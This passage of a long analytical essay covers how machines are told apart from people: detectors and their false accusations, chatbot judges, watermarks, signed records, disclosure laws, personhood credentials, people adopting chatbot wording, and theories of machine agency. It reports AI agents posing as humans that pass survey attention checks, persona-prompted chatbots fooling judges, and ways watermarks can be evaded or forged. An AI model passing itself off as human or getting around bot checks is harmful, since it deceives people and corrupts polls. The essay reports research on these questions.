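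The experienced readers relied on words that chatbots overuse, such as "crucial" and "vibrant", and on formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. The inexperienced readers tended to suspect any unusual word or neutral tone. Jones and Bergen found no such benefit from experience, but their judges had far less text to judge, and the best machine had a persona prompt. Russell and colleagues recruited four of their five experts because they resembled a reader who had already done well, so ordinary chatbot users may not do as well.

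The best commercial detectors match these readers and cost far less. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on texts of different kinds, lengths and origins. One of them, Pangram, almost never mistook human writing for machine writing or the reverse, and this mostly held for passages of fewer than 50 words. The others were less consistent. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, reported that two detection tools reached 88 per cent accuracy, clearly above their human readers.

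### When the detector accuses a person

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution first decide what share of human writers it is willing to accuse falsely, and then compare detectors at that limit. With a limit of 0.5 per cent, Pangram was the only detector that still caught AI text reliably. Even a rate that low can make a large share of accusations false when few people cheat. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of human essays and catches 98 per cent of machine ones. If a tenth of the essays come from machines, it flags 980 machine essays and 45 human ones. If only one essay in a hundred comes from a machine, it flags 98 machine essays and about 50 human ones, so about a third of the accusations are false.

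Detectors also make more errors with some groups of writers than with others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors flagged 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written. They treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Newer detectors may do much better, but a detector with a low average error rate can still be wrong far more often about one group.

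The Australian broadcaster ABC reported in October 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them involving AI. The university said the figures were overstated, but confirmed that it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigation. It stopped using its AI detector in March 2025. A dismissal does not prove that the student wrote the essay, since the university may have lacked evidence. Students who did write their essays may also have trouble proving it unless they kept their drafts.

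### Chatbots as judges

Chatbots can be poor at recognising other chatbots. In a study published in October 2026, researchers at Paris Cité University had seven chatbots from early 2025, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ask an unknown partner up to ten questions and decide whether it was human. The chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests (Agarwal, 2026, *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*).

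Müller (2026), in *KI scheitert am umgekehrten Turing-Test*, reports that the chatbots also questioned 20 members of the research group. On average, they rated machines 88 per cent likely to be human and people 78 per cent. They asked mostly about emotions, memories and behaviour, and usually justified their verdicts by how authentic the partner's personality or feelings seemed. Their three successes were all against machines given only a brief instruction to pass as human.

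The result is less bad than it sounds, because a judge that called everyone human would catch no machines and still be right about every person. But the chatbots judged the machines more human than the people, as Jones and Bergen's judges did with GPT-4.5. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a similar bias in small group chats, where AI judges too often judged other participants to be human, while people did considerably better.

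A forced choice between two conversations removes that bias, and newer models do well at it. Judges in *Inverse Turing Bench* had to say which of two transcripts contained the human witness. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 76 per cent and GPTZero 89 per cent. The people who held the original conversations were right about 55 per cent of the time on the same pairs.

The two kinds of program made mistakes in different cases. Claude's accuracy fell from 96 per cent to 59 per cent when the machine had a persona prompt, while GPTZero's barely changed. Against ELIZA, Claude was right every time and GPTZero only 59 per cent of the time. GPTZero looks for statistical patterns typical of modern language models, and ELIZA's output has none of them. The judging models were newer than the machines they judged and may have been trained on their writing, so they might do worse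 against chatbots of their own generation.

### Machines that answer surveys

Online surveys are unusually vulnerable to bots because each respondent answers only once, often by ticking boxes. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood reported in *PNAS* that he had built an AI agent that answered surveys while posing as a person of a given age, income and background. It passed 99.8 per cent of attention checks, the trick questions that pollsters use to catch bots and careless people. These checks worked on older bots because those bots did not understand the questions.

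Westwood also calculated how many fake answers it would have taken to change which candidate was ahead in seven national polls before the 2024 American presidential election. The number was between 10 and 52 per poll, at about five cents each. This shows what a cheat could do, and is no estimate of how many respondents are machines now. Pollsters can look for odd patterns across a whole sample, such as answers that vary too little, but 52 machines among 1,500 respondents would hardly affect them. (Timing can help where machines act repeatedly. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the regularity of an agent's posts is evidence of whether a person is directing it.)

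### Watermarks and signed records

Developers can make machine text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a pattern that readers do not notice but a program can find. In a common scheme described by Sadasivan and colleagues, software divides the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list before the model writes each piece of text. The division looks random but is based on the previous piece. The model then favours pieces on the green list, and a detector that can reconstruct the lists counts how many green pieces a text contains.

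If half the vocabulary is green each time, a person writing 200 pieces will use about 100 green ones. A watermarked text might have 140, which a person would reach by chance about once in 100 million texts. In a message of 20 pieces, the same proportion is 14 green ones, which a person would reach about 6 per cent of the time. A watermark therefore needs a reasonable length of text, though much less than other statistical evidence needs. On news articles, one version detected 99.8 per cent of machine texts while flagging 1 per cent of human ones. Google has used a watermark in its Gemini chatbot since 2024.

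A watermark increases the total variation distance between machine and human text, so it can overcome the pessimistic bound on detection even if the model otherwise writes exactly as people do. But it works only on models whose developers add it. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that every major developer would have to take part, and anyone can run a freely available model without a watermark. A text with no watermark may therefore still come from a machine. They also showed that outsiders can sometimes forge a watermark, so finding one does not prove that a machine wrote the text.

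A signed record instead documents where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others developed, a camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a picture and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and any later change to the file makes the check fail. As AI improves, a valid signature does not become weaker evidence, as a detector's score does.

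The signature shows that a certain device or program produced the file, but not that the picture is true, since a real camera can photograph a staged scene. Many genuine files also have no record, because older cameras do not make one and some websites remove it when people upload a picture. Written text is even harder to verify, because a word processor could certify that somebody typed a letter on a certain evening, but not that she thought of the words herself.

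### Counterfeit people and the duty to disclose

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Atlantic* in May 2023 that making "counterfeit people" should be a crime, as making counterfeit money is. People can hardly help treating anything that talks sensibly as a person, he argued, so whoever controls large numbers of convincing fakes can distract, confuse and persuade them. Democracy depends on citizens who are informed enough to consent to how they are governed, and Dennett thought they could not stay informed enough if they no longer knew whom to trust. He wanted severe penalties for people who make such fakes or pass them on, including technology executives.

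He thought that a ban was practical because countries already protect banknotes from counterfeiting. Many notes carry a pattern that photocopiers and scanners are programmed to detect and not copy, and he proposed that AI companies put a comparable mark in everything their systems produce. The comparison with money is weaker on this point. A central bank can mark genuine notes because it makes all of them, but no institution makes people, so the mark has to go on the fakes. Fraudsters then have a strong incentive to use a system that doesn't add one.

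Labels may also do less than Dennett hoped, even where everyone uses them. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy, telling some that an AI had written them and others that a human expert had. Most believed the label, but the arguments changed their minds by about the same amount whichever label they saw. People can therefore know that a machine wrote a text and still find it just as persuasive. Labels would still protect people who care about the difference for its own sake, such as a man who thinks he has been writing to a woman for six months when he has been writing to a machine.

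Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video that their systems generate. Those with systems already on the market had until early December 2026 to add the marks. Publishers must label AI-written text on matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

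China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-generated content since September 2025. A California law in force since January 2026 covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. Operators must tell users that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must give a reminder every three hours to users they know are children.

Rules requiring AI systems to be disclosed work better on identifiable companies than on swindlers, but companies account for much of the confusion. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 500 people in Britain and read 50 online discussions about cases where someone was unsure whether they were dealing with an AI. By far the most common case was an automated service, such as a customer-service chatbot, that did not disclose what it was. The institute also collected 3,152 questions people would ask a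 system to find out whether it is an AI, and uses them to test whether AI systems say that they are.

### Proof of personhood

Fraudsters will not label their machines, so in 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed personhood credentials, which would let people prove that they are human. An issuer, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person who does not already have its credential, then stores one on her phone. When she joins a website, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The site receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she uses that site but differs on every other site. She can therefore open only one account per site, and two sites cannot compare records to discover that she uses both.

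The largest working scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. It photographs people's irises with a metal sphere and converts each pattern into a code, so that nobody can enrol twice. Critics worry about privacy, particularly because people cannot replace an iris as they can a stolen password. In March 2024 Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data, and in May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had gathered there. Adler and colleagues' proposal uses mathematics to hide a user's identity from websites, but the issuer still knows who has enrolled, and a government that issues credentials could refuse them to a critic or cancel them.

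Credentials can also exclude real people. According to the World Bank, roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have no suitable phone, or have an eye condition that prevents a scanner from working. A site that requires credentials would shut these people out along with the bots. Adler and colleagues suggest helping them by having several issuers that use different methods. But someone could then get a credential from each issuer, so every added issuer weakens the limit of one account per person.

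Verified people can also lend or sell their accounts to someone who runs machines on them. Credentials make this more expensive but don't prevent it. If people charge $20 for the use of an account, a network of 10,000 fake users on a social media site costs $200,000, which would deter many spammers. Adding the 52 fake respondents in Westwood's calculation to a poll would cost about $1,000, which a political campaign could easily afford. Lending doesn't always involve fraud. A verified user may have an AI agent answer her messages while she is at work, and the people who write to her cannot tell from her credential which of the answers she has read.

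## How people come to write, speak and act more like machines

Machines can also become harder to tell from people because people change. Someone may pick up a chatbot's style, as she might a colleague's favourite phrase, and keep it even when she no longer uses the chatbot. She may also send text the chatbot wrote under her own name, or use a system that accepts only a few responses, so that all its users behave much alike. These last two effects would end if she stopped using the machine.

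### The reverse Turing test

In 2014 the legal scholar Brett Frischmann proposed reversing the Turing test to ask when people behave so much like machines that an observer cannot tell them apart. He and the philosopher Evan Selinger developed the idea in their 2018 book *Re-Engineering Humanity*. They were interested in settings designed to make people predictable, and one of their main examples is the online contract. A website shows a long document and an "I agree" button, and people click the button automatically, much as a thermostat switches on the heating.

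Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch tested whether people read the terms they agree to online by inviting 543 students to join an invented social network. Its terms of service required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. The 98 per cent of students who missed this clause behaved much like a program that clicks "I agree" on every page.

The philosopher John Danaher points out in *Reverse Turing Tests* (2016) how much the setting matters. Just as typed messages hid the machine's body in Turing's game, a setting can hide what is distinctive about a person. If an observer sees only clicks on a web page, the total variation distance between the observed behaviour of a student and that of a clicking program is close to zero. But this likeness comes from the web page, and the observer could end it by asking the student a question.

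Frischmann suggested four abilities that a reverse test might examine. Two are doing long sums without error and making up random numbers. People are bad at making up random numbers because they avoid repeats. For example, 100 tosses of a fair coin have about an 80% chance of including a run of at least six heads or six tails, but people who invent 100 tosses seldom include one. Danaher sees little moral significance in either ability, since nobody thinks someone is less human for being good at arithmetic.

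Danaher takes the other two, common sense and strict rationality, more seriously. A driver who trusts a map app over the road in front of her has given up some common sense. Many American employers enrol workers in a pension plan automatically, so a worker who does nothing saves as a perfectly rational agent would. Danaher thinks people may look very machine-like in a society full of such nudges. But the worker hasn't calculated anything, and automatic enrolment works only because of the human habit of leaving things as they are.

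### Suggested replies

Email and chat programs that suggest replies restrict people less than a single button does, because users can usually ignore the suggestions and type their own reply. But the suggestions come from a narrow range. According to *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023), Google drew its suggestions from a fairly small, human-vetted list, and filtered out emotional statements after early versions kept proposing "I love you" as a reply to bosses and siblings alike. Choosing one of three replies conveys at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information, while a typed sentence may convey fifty.

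Wenker tested the effect on 346 employees of two large German companies. They answered twelve emails adapted from a sales director's inbox. Each email came with three suggested replies, but the employees could always write their own. One group saw suggestions written by colleagues, another saw AI suggestions, and a third saw the AI suggestions but had only a few seconds per email. Software scored the tone of every reply from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

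| Group | Tone of suggestions | Tone of replies | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written suggestions | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92% |
| AI suggestions | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87% |
| AI suggestions, little time | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83% |

The AI suggestions were 0.19 more positive than the human ones. Among employees who weren't under time pressure, those who saw the AI suggestions sent replies that were 0.11 more positive, so more than half of the difference carried over. Every group saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far the replies differed from what people would have written alone.

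Wenker interprets the shift as a loss of agency, but the employees also resisted. Those in a hurry accepted fewer suggestions, and when an email asked two questions at once, 46 per cent of them wrote their own answer. Some typed out a suggested sentence by hand, apparently to feel that it was theirs. One complained that "we are degenerating more and more into robots".

### Handing over the wording

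When people use a chatbot to draft text, its habits appear in writing they sign. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) tracked the em dash, a long dash that chatbots are known for using, in medRxiv preprints, which are medical papers posted before peer review. The share of preprints with an em dash in the discussion section roughly tripled after chatbots became available, reaching almost one in five in 2025. Boilerplate sections of the same papers barely changed. The timing fits the use of chatbots for drafting or polishing, though an em dash in any one paper isn't evidence of who wrote it.

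Experiments show that this kind of help makes different people's writing more alike. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes one by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without a language model. Essays written with InstructGPT, a model trained on human preferences, were more similar and less varied in vocabulary and content. A base model, which lacks that training, did not have this effect. The parts that people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the writers had let the model supply some of the wording but had not adopted its style.

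Ideas from a model can make individual stories better but the stories as a group more alike, as Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found in an experiment cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). AI suggestions may also pull writing towards one culture. When Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha gave AI suggestions to 118 people in India and the United States, the Indian participants' writing became more Western. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes this as a shift towards the styles that the model represents most strongly.

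Editing removes only some of the features typical of chatbot writing. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised chatbot drafts to match their own style. They cut 23 per cent of the 254 em dashes in the drafts and seldom removed the words that researchers associate with AI.

Showing that whole websites are converging is much harder. Researchers often have a program turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely the lists point in the same direction. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT's release. Lengthening the excerpts from 10 words to 150 raised the similarity score by eight times the reported change. When they swapped every comment for a random one of similar length,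 81 per cent of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals remained. The difference disappeared once they compared comments of similar length. The controlled experiments are less prone to this error if the groups write texts of similar length, but claims that a forum has grown more uniform over several years need checking for it.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people are picking up words from chatbots, because a "delve" in a written text may have come straight from a chatbot. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared 1,326 episodes of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, totalling 22 million words. Of 20 words that chatbots overuse, 14 became more common and 6 became less common. Use of the 20 words together rose by about 23 per cent, while use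 of their synonyms hardly changed.

Only five of the increases were statistically significant, and "crucial" and "realm" declined significantly. "Surpass" had the largest relative increase, from 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day would go from saying it about once every six weeks to about once every two and a half weeks.

*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is a far larger study and links the change more closely to ChatGPT. The researchers have since extended it to 824,634 largely unscripted podcast episodes, up to April 2026. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they predicted later use from a mix of other words whose popularity had previously followed the same course. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science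 and technology episodes than predicted. In sports podcasts the word became slightly less common. Anderson and colleagues had found a similar rise in "delve", of 47 per cent, but in too few occurrences to rule out chance.

Use of "delve" then fell, and by early 2026 it was 15 per cent below the predicted level in science and technology shows, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed above theirs. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI. OpenAI's newer models also use it less.

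The same researchers tested whether talking to a chatbot can change someone's vocabulary. In a picture-guessing game, 496 people played with a chatbot that secretly used only one of two synonyms, such as "mug" but never "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 per cent of the time and the other synonym 23 per cent. Only 15 players had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary. Because each player saw one word or the other at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference, but the researchers did not check whether it lasted until the next day.

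People copy a chatbot's words as they copy one another's. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that users adapt their language to a chatbot about as much as people do to each other, and less than the chatbot adapts to them. In *Mind the Style* (2026), users showed little sign of adopting the chatbot's general style during short conversations about a navigation task. People seem to pick up a useful noun more easily than a style.

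### People who are taken for machines

Judges in Turing tests sometimes mistake a real person for a machine. Researchers call this the confederate effect, because the people who take part alongside the programs are known as confederates. At the first Loebner Prize, in 1991, three judges took Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, for a computer. One thought no human could know so much about him. In the 2003 contest, both human participants received the rating "definitely a machine" from two judges. The mistake also depends on what judges expect machines to be like, so it can happen even when nobody has become more machine-like.

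Such expectations now affect ordinary writers. In *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, Miranda (2026) reports that readers say his writing sounds like AI because of its dashes, though he learned to use them from a writing manual long before ChatGPT. Text detectors make similar mistakes. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) covers writers who say editors' software wrongly flagged their work as AI.

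Some writers change their style to seem human. In *What the AI inquisition means for writers*, Hogan (2026) describes how an editor told her that a detector had rated her essay 20 per cent AI. She lowered the score by making some sentences shorter and "sloppier", but felt that this took her further from the voice the website was paying for. She later got a perfect human score for her essay about the episode by adding typing errors. 程 (2026) says he or she slipped in a wrong character for the same reason in *为了去AI味，人类开始主动写烂文章了……*, a Chinese column about people who deliberately write badly to seem human.

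The column also says, without giving a source, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes only an eighth as often as people do. If that is right, a dash is now evidence that a person wrote the text, and writers who remove their dashes make their prose more like the newest model's. Hogan's typing errors and a persona prompt that tells a chatbot to be careless both imitate the same popular idea of human writing, so the resulting texts could look alike.

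These accounts don't show how common the behaviour is, and the experimental evidence is thin. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned about half of them that a detector would check their writing. Judges who compared a warned writer's piece with an unwarned writer's picked the warned one as human 54 per cent of the time. Tabach's significance test treats 1,999 verdicts as independent, but they concern only 41 pieces of writing, so one or two unusually convincing writers could account for the result. Both groups had copied most of their text from the chatbot, and no measured feature of their writing differed between the groups.

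### Whether people are really converging with machines

Languages have always borrowed, and new technology has often speeded this up. Printing helped to standardise written language, and English speakers took up "touch base" and "awesome" without chatbots. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of the words chatbots favour were becoming more common before 2022, so chatbots may have amplified a change already under way. Yakura and colleagues allowed for earlier trends and found no similar jump at earlier dates, which makes coincidence less likely. But their comparison covers only English-language podcasts, whose hosts and guests may encounter more machine writing than most people do.

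The psychologist Morteza Dehghani says in Axios's *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) that even people who don't use chatbots are starting to write like them. Tom Juzek, a linguist who worked on the smaller podcast study, is more cautious, and says in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* that "causality is really hard to show". Someone who doesn't use chatbots could pick up new words from machine text, from friends who use chatbots, or from somewhere else.

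Even if people do copy machines, the two may become only slightly harder to tell apart. Suppose the machine says "fine" 70 per cent of the time, and people who copy it go from saying it 50 per cent of the time to 55 per cent. The total variation distance falls from 0.2 to 0.15, and the best judge's accuracy after one reply falls from 60 to 57.5 per cent. After a hundred independent replies, the judge is still right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent before the copying. A judge can also use any other difference, such as the emotional tone that distinguished machines from people in Pagan and colleagues' tests.

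Evidence of lasting convergence would have to come from following the same people for years. Anderson and colleagues propose recording how much machine-written text each speaker encounters, how much they use AI, and how their choice of words changes. Researchers could also pay a random half of regular users to give up chatbots for several months, then record everyone's unscripted speech. Any machine-like habits that lasted in the people who quit would be copied, because they would have had no suggestions to accept during those months.

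The researchers would also need to keep a fixed sample of machine text, since a person could grow more like the ChatGPT of 2023 while OpenAI's newer models became less like either. Each year they could train a new classifier to tell that sample from people's unaided writing on the same topics and at the same length, because an old classifier might miss new differences. If accuracy kept falling, and fell most for the people who had used chatbots most, that would be good evidence that people's own writing had become more like the machine text.

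## Whether behaving like a person makes a machine an agent

An agent is something that can act and not merely move. A woman who jumps into a swimming pool acts, but a woman who slips on the wet edge and falls in does not, even though both make the same splash, because what led up to the splash was different. Whether machines act as people do is therefore a separate question from whether anyone can tell them apart, and philosophers disagree about whether behaviour alone can show that a machine is an agent.

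### Turing's reply about other minds

Turing came close to this question when he answered Jefferson, the surgeon who wanted a machine's sonnet to come from emotions it had felt. Turing replied that the only way to be certain that a machine, or another man, thinks is to be that machine or that man, so anyone who insists on certainty must doubt that other people think at all. In practice people follow what Turing called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to accept the imitation game as a test rather than doubt that other people think.

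He also imagined an oral examination for the sonnet-writing machine. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Teachers use such examinations to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learned it by heart. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep answering like this.

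Turing's reply works against anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't make a machine's behaviour as good evidence as a person's. When a man groans and holds his jaw, his dentist also knows that he has nerves in his teeth like hers, and she knows what toothache feels like. Nobody has that kind of supporting evidence about a machine.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that would do well in any such test without thinking. He was arguing against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

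A huge team of programmers lists every one of the finitely many hour-long conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores the list in the machine. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The list covers everything the judge could type in an hour, so the machine always has a sensible reply, and a longer list would do the same for a longer test.

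Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever reply in advance. He compared it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly only because the grandmasters come up with his moves. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He didn't think the process had to be human, and he allowed that Martians who reasoned by quite different mechanisms could be as intelligent as people.

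The obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. Block's own rough estimate for an hour's test was $10^{1500}$ conversations. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, worked out how long a test such a machine could pass. He took ordinary speech to carry about 16.7 bits of information a second, so each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store of $N$ bits therefore lasts for roughly

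$$t = \frac{\log_2 N}{16.7}\ \text{seconds}.$$

In Shieber's calculations, a store the size of the universe, with one bit in every smallest meaningful unit of volume, could hold a lookup table for 37 seconds of conversation. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store cuts this to 27 seconds. A sphere a mile in radius, with a more realistic trillion bits per cubic centimetre, could hold a table for less than six seconds. By the same formula, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, could hold a table for about two and a half seconds, so such models are not using a table of that kind to hold fifteen-minute conversations.

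Shieber thought his result defeated Block's objection. Block had already argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. Both can be right, since Block's example shows that intelligence isn't the same as a capacity for sensible replies. Shieber's arithmetic shows that, in the actual universe, a long sensible conversation is still good evidence that the machine hasn't simply memorised it.

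Some critics go further and argue that the example misleads people by prompting them to picture a stupid mechanism that could never exist. Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) sets out this reply, which critics first made to a related argument by the philosopher John Searle. They say we could explain how a program small enough to build converses so well only by supposing that it contains abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds the reply extremely interesting but declines to take a side. Block answers that anyone who adds a condition about size has already conceded that the inner process matters.

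A program's small size does not show that it is intelligent. ELIZA fooled some people with about two hundred lines of code and no intelligence. Block also suggested that a modest lookup table and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored in long tests and stop listening. Researchers therefore have to look inside a language model to find out how it gets its answers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a model that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised answers, then developed a general method and discarded what it had memorised. This shows that a trained network can do more than store examples, but it does not show how much of a chatbot's talk comes from general methods.

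### What else an agent might need

Dennett wanted to ban counterfeit people, but his standard for agency was low. In his view, something is an agent if the best way to predict its behaviour is to assume that it has beliefs and goals and acts rationally on them. He called this approach the intentional stance. For example, a good chess player may predict a program's next move by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed an undefended rook, which is more practical than tracing currents through its circuits. The program resembles a person in hardly any other way, so a machine can be an agent in Dennett's sense without passing a Turing test.

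A machine that passes may also have different goals from the ones it seems to have. Suppose a chatbot with a student persona writes that it is starving and about to go out for a burrito. If the judge assumes that it is hungry, she may predict its next few messages, but she will wrongly expect it to go out and eat. She would predict its behaviour better by assuming that it aims to play whatever part its instructions describe.

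Other philosophers and scientists think an agent must have intentions of its own, and that useful predictions are not enough. Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks*, hold that machines do not generate their own intentions, so any agency they have is best described through their designers' intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model does not choose, because it only turns inputs into probabilities and draws from them at random, and that it does not own its statements as commitments.

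The point about probabilities is weak, because a person's typed replies also have probabilities, which a big enough table could list, and that does not show that she never chooses. The point about commitments is stronger. If a woman promises on Monday to return a book, her friend can hold her to it on Friday, while a chatbot without a memory has no record of what it promised. But developers can give a chatbot a memory and train it to keep its promises, so the objection may apply only to some machines.

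In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) argues that an agent's actions can also be explained by its reasons, whereas a mosquito's bite has only a biological explanation. In his example, a household robot leaves the dishes unwashed and explains that its joints are rusting and that its mechanic has told it to avoid water until they are coated. Hooker thinks the robot's owner can rationally regard it as an agent if she can regularly explain its behaviour by such reasons, even if she also knows its program well enough to predict what it will do.

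Language models make this condition look easier to meet than it is, because they can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. The owner could check by having the joints coated. If the robot still refuses to wash up, and gives a new excuse, the rust was probably not its reason. (People also invent reasons after the fact, so a few failures would not rule the robot out.)

*Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated 2026), describes agency using seven capacities, each a matter of degree, rather than a single condition. An agent can represent its surroundings and its options, have goals, estimate how well each option would serve them, choose between options, plan and monitor a series of actions, learn when results differ from what it expected, and do all this without outside control.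 A sponge larva has a few of these capacities to a small degree, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle but cannot plan. A grain of sand carried along the same path by the current has none.

By this measure, an AI agent that writes stilted prose but can book train tickets is more of an agent than a charming chatbot that can only reply. Chai and Railton add that people still set most of the final goals of today's AI agents, and the agents choose only the steps towards them. This limits their agency, but many employees also work towards goals set by others for much of the working day.

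Some people would add that something must be at stake for the agent. A larva may die if it settles in the wrong place, but a chess program is not harmed by losing. Chai and Railton, discussing how the law might treat AI agents, require only that an agent be open to benefits and harms in the sense of positive and negative incentives. A program that learns from rewards meets that condition. Requiring that the outcome matter to the agent is a stricter condition, and probably one that only a conscious agent could meet.

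Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have experiences such as pain, though they stress how little anyone understands about what produces such experiences. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, claims to settle the question by comparing a language model with a lookup table that gives the same replies. If a theory implies that the model is conscious but the table is not, its prediction changes while the behaviour used to test it stays the same, and Hoel counts the theory as refuted. If the theory implies that both are conscious, it depends only on behaviour, so no behaviour could ever count against it. Hoel infers that no testable theory could imply that today's models are conscious, and therefore that they are not.

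The last step is doubtful, because a theory could be true even if nobody could test it. The argument might also imply that people aren't conscious. Hoel replies that it doesn't apply to people because they never stop learning, whereas a chatbot's network stays fixed once it is in use. But a table of Block's kind lists whole histories, so a long enough one would seem to reproduce a person's learning too.

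### Why imitation weakens the evidence

The more likely a speaker is to make a remark even if a conclusion is false, the less the remark supports that conclusion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a machine can feel pain, and the machine then says "That hurts". If it had never come across human talk about pain, it would be unlikely to say this without feeling something. If the chance of the remark is 50 per cent when the machine feels pain and 0.1 per cent when it doesn't, the remark raises the probability that it feels pain from 10 to 98 per cent. But a language model has learned from many human complaints, so it might say "That hurts" almost as often without feeling pain. If the chance is 50 per cent when it feels pain and 45 per cent when it doesn't, the remark raises the probability from 10 to only 11 per cent.

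*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) calls this the problem of gaming the test. It discusses the philosopher Susan Schneider's proposed remedy, which is to test only systems that have had no access to writing about consciousness. But a language model trained without such writing would presumably not understand the questions.

A model's denial that it is sentient is also weak evidence, because the model may have learned it in training. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026), one of Alibaba's Qwen models gave "yes" an average probability of 0.97 on questions about whether humans are sentient and 0.12 on the same questions about itself. A program that read the model's internal activity gave similar figures, which suggests that the model wasn't hiding a different answer. But it could have learned that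 answer from what people write about computers, or from developers who trained it not to claim feelings.

Imitation weakens evidence about abilities much less than evidence about feelings. A machine can repeat a report of toothache without having one, but it can't solve a new equation just by repeating how people talk about equations. If an AI agent finds that a train has been cancelled and books a coach that arrives in time for the same meeting, it has shown that it can plan, wherever it learned to. Turing's oral examination is therefore a better test of understanding than of feeling. Most of Chai and Railton's seven capacities can also be tested in a way that consciousness can't.

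Imitation could also hide real consciousness. *AI Consciousness*, a manifesto by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, warns that millions of users will mistake mimicry for a human-like mind, but also that AI might develop a kind of consciousness profoundly unlike ours. Such a machine, trained on human writing, might still describe its experiences in human terms that do not fit them.

### Who answers for what a machine does

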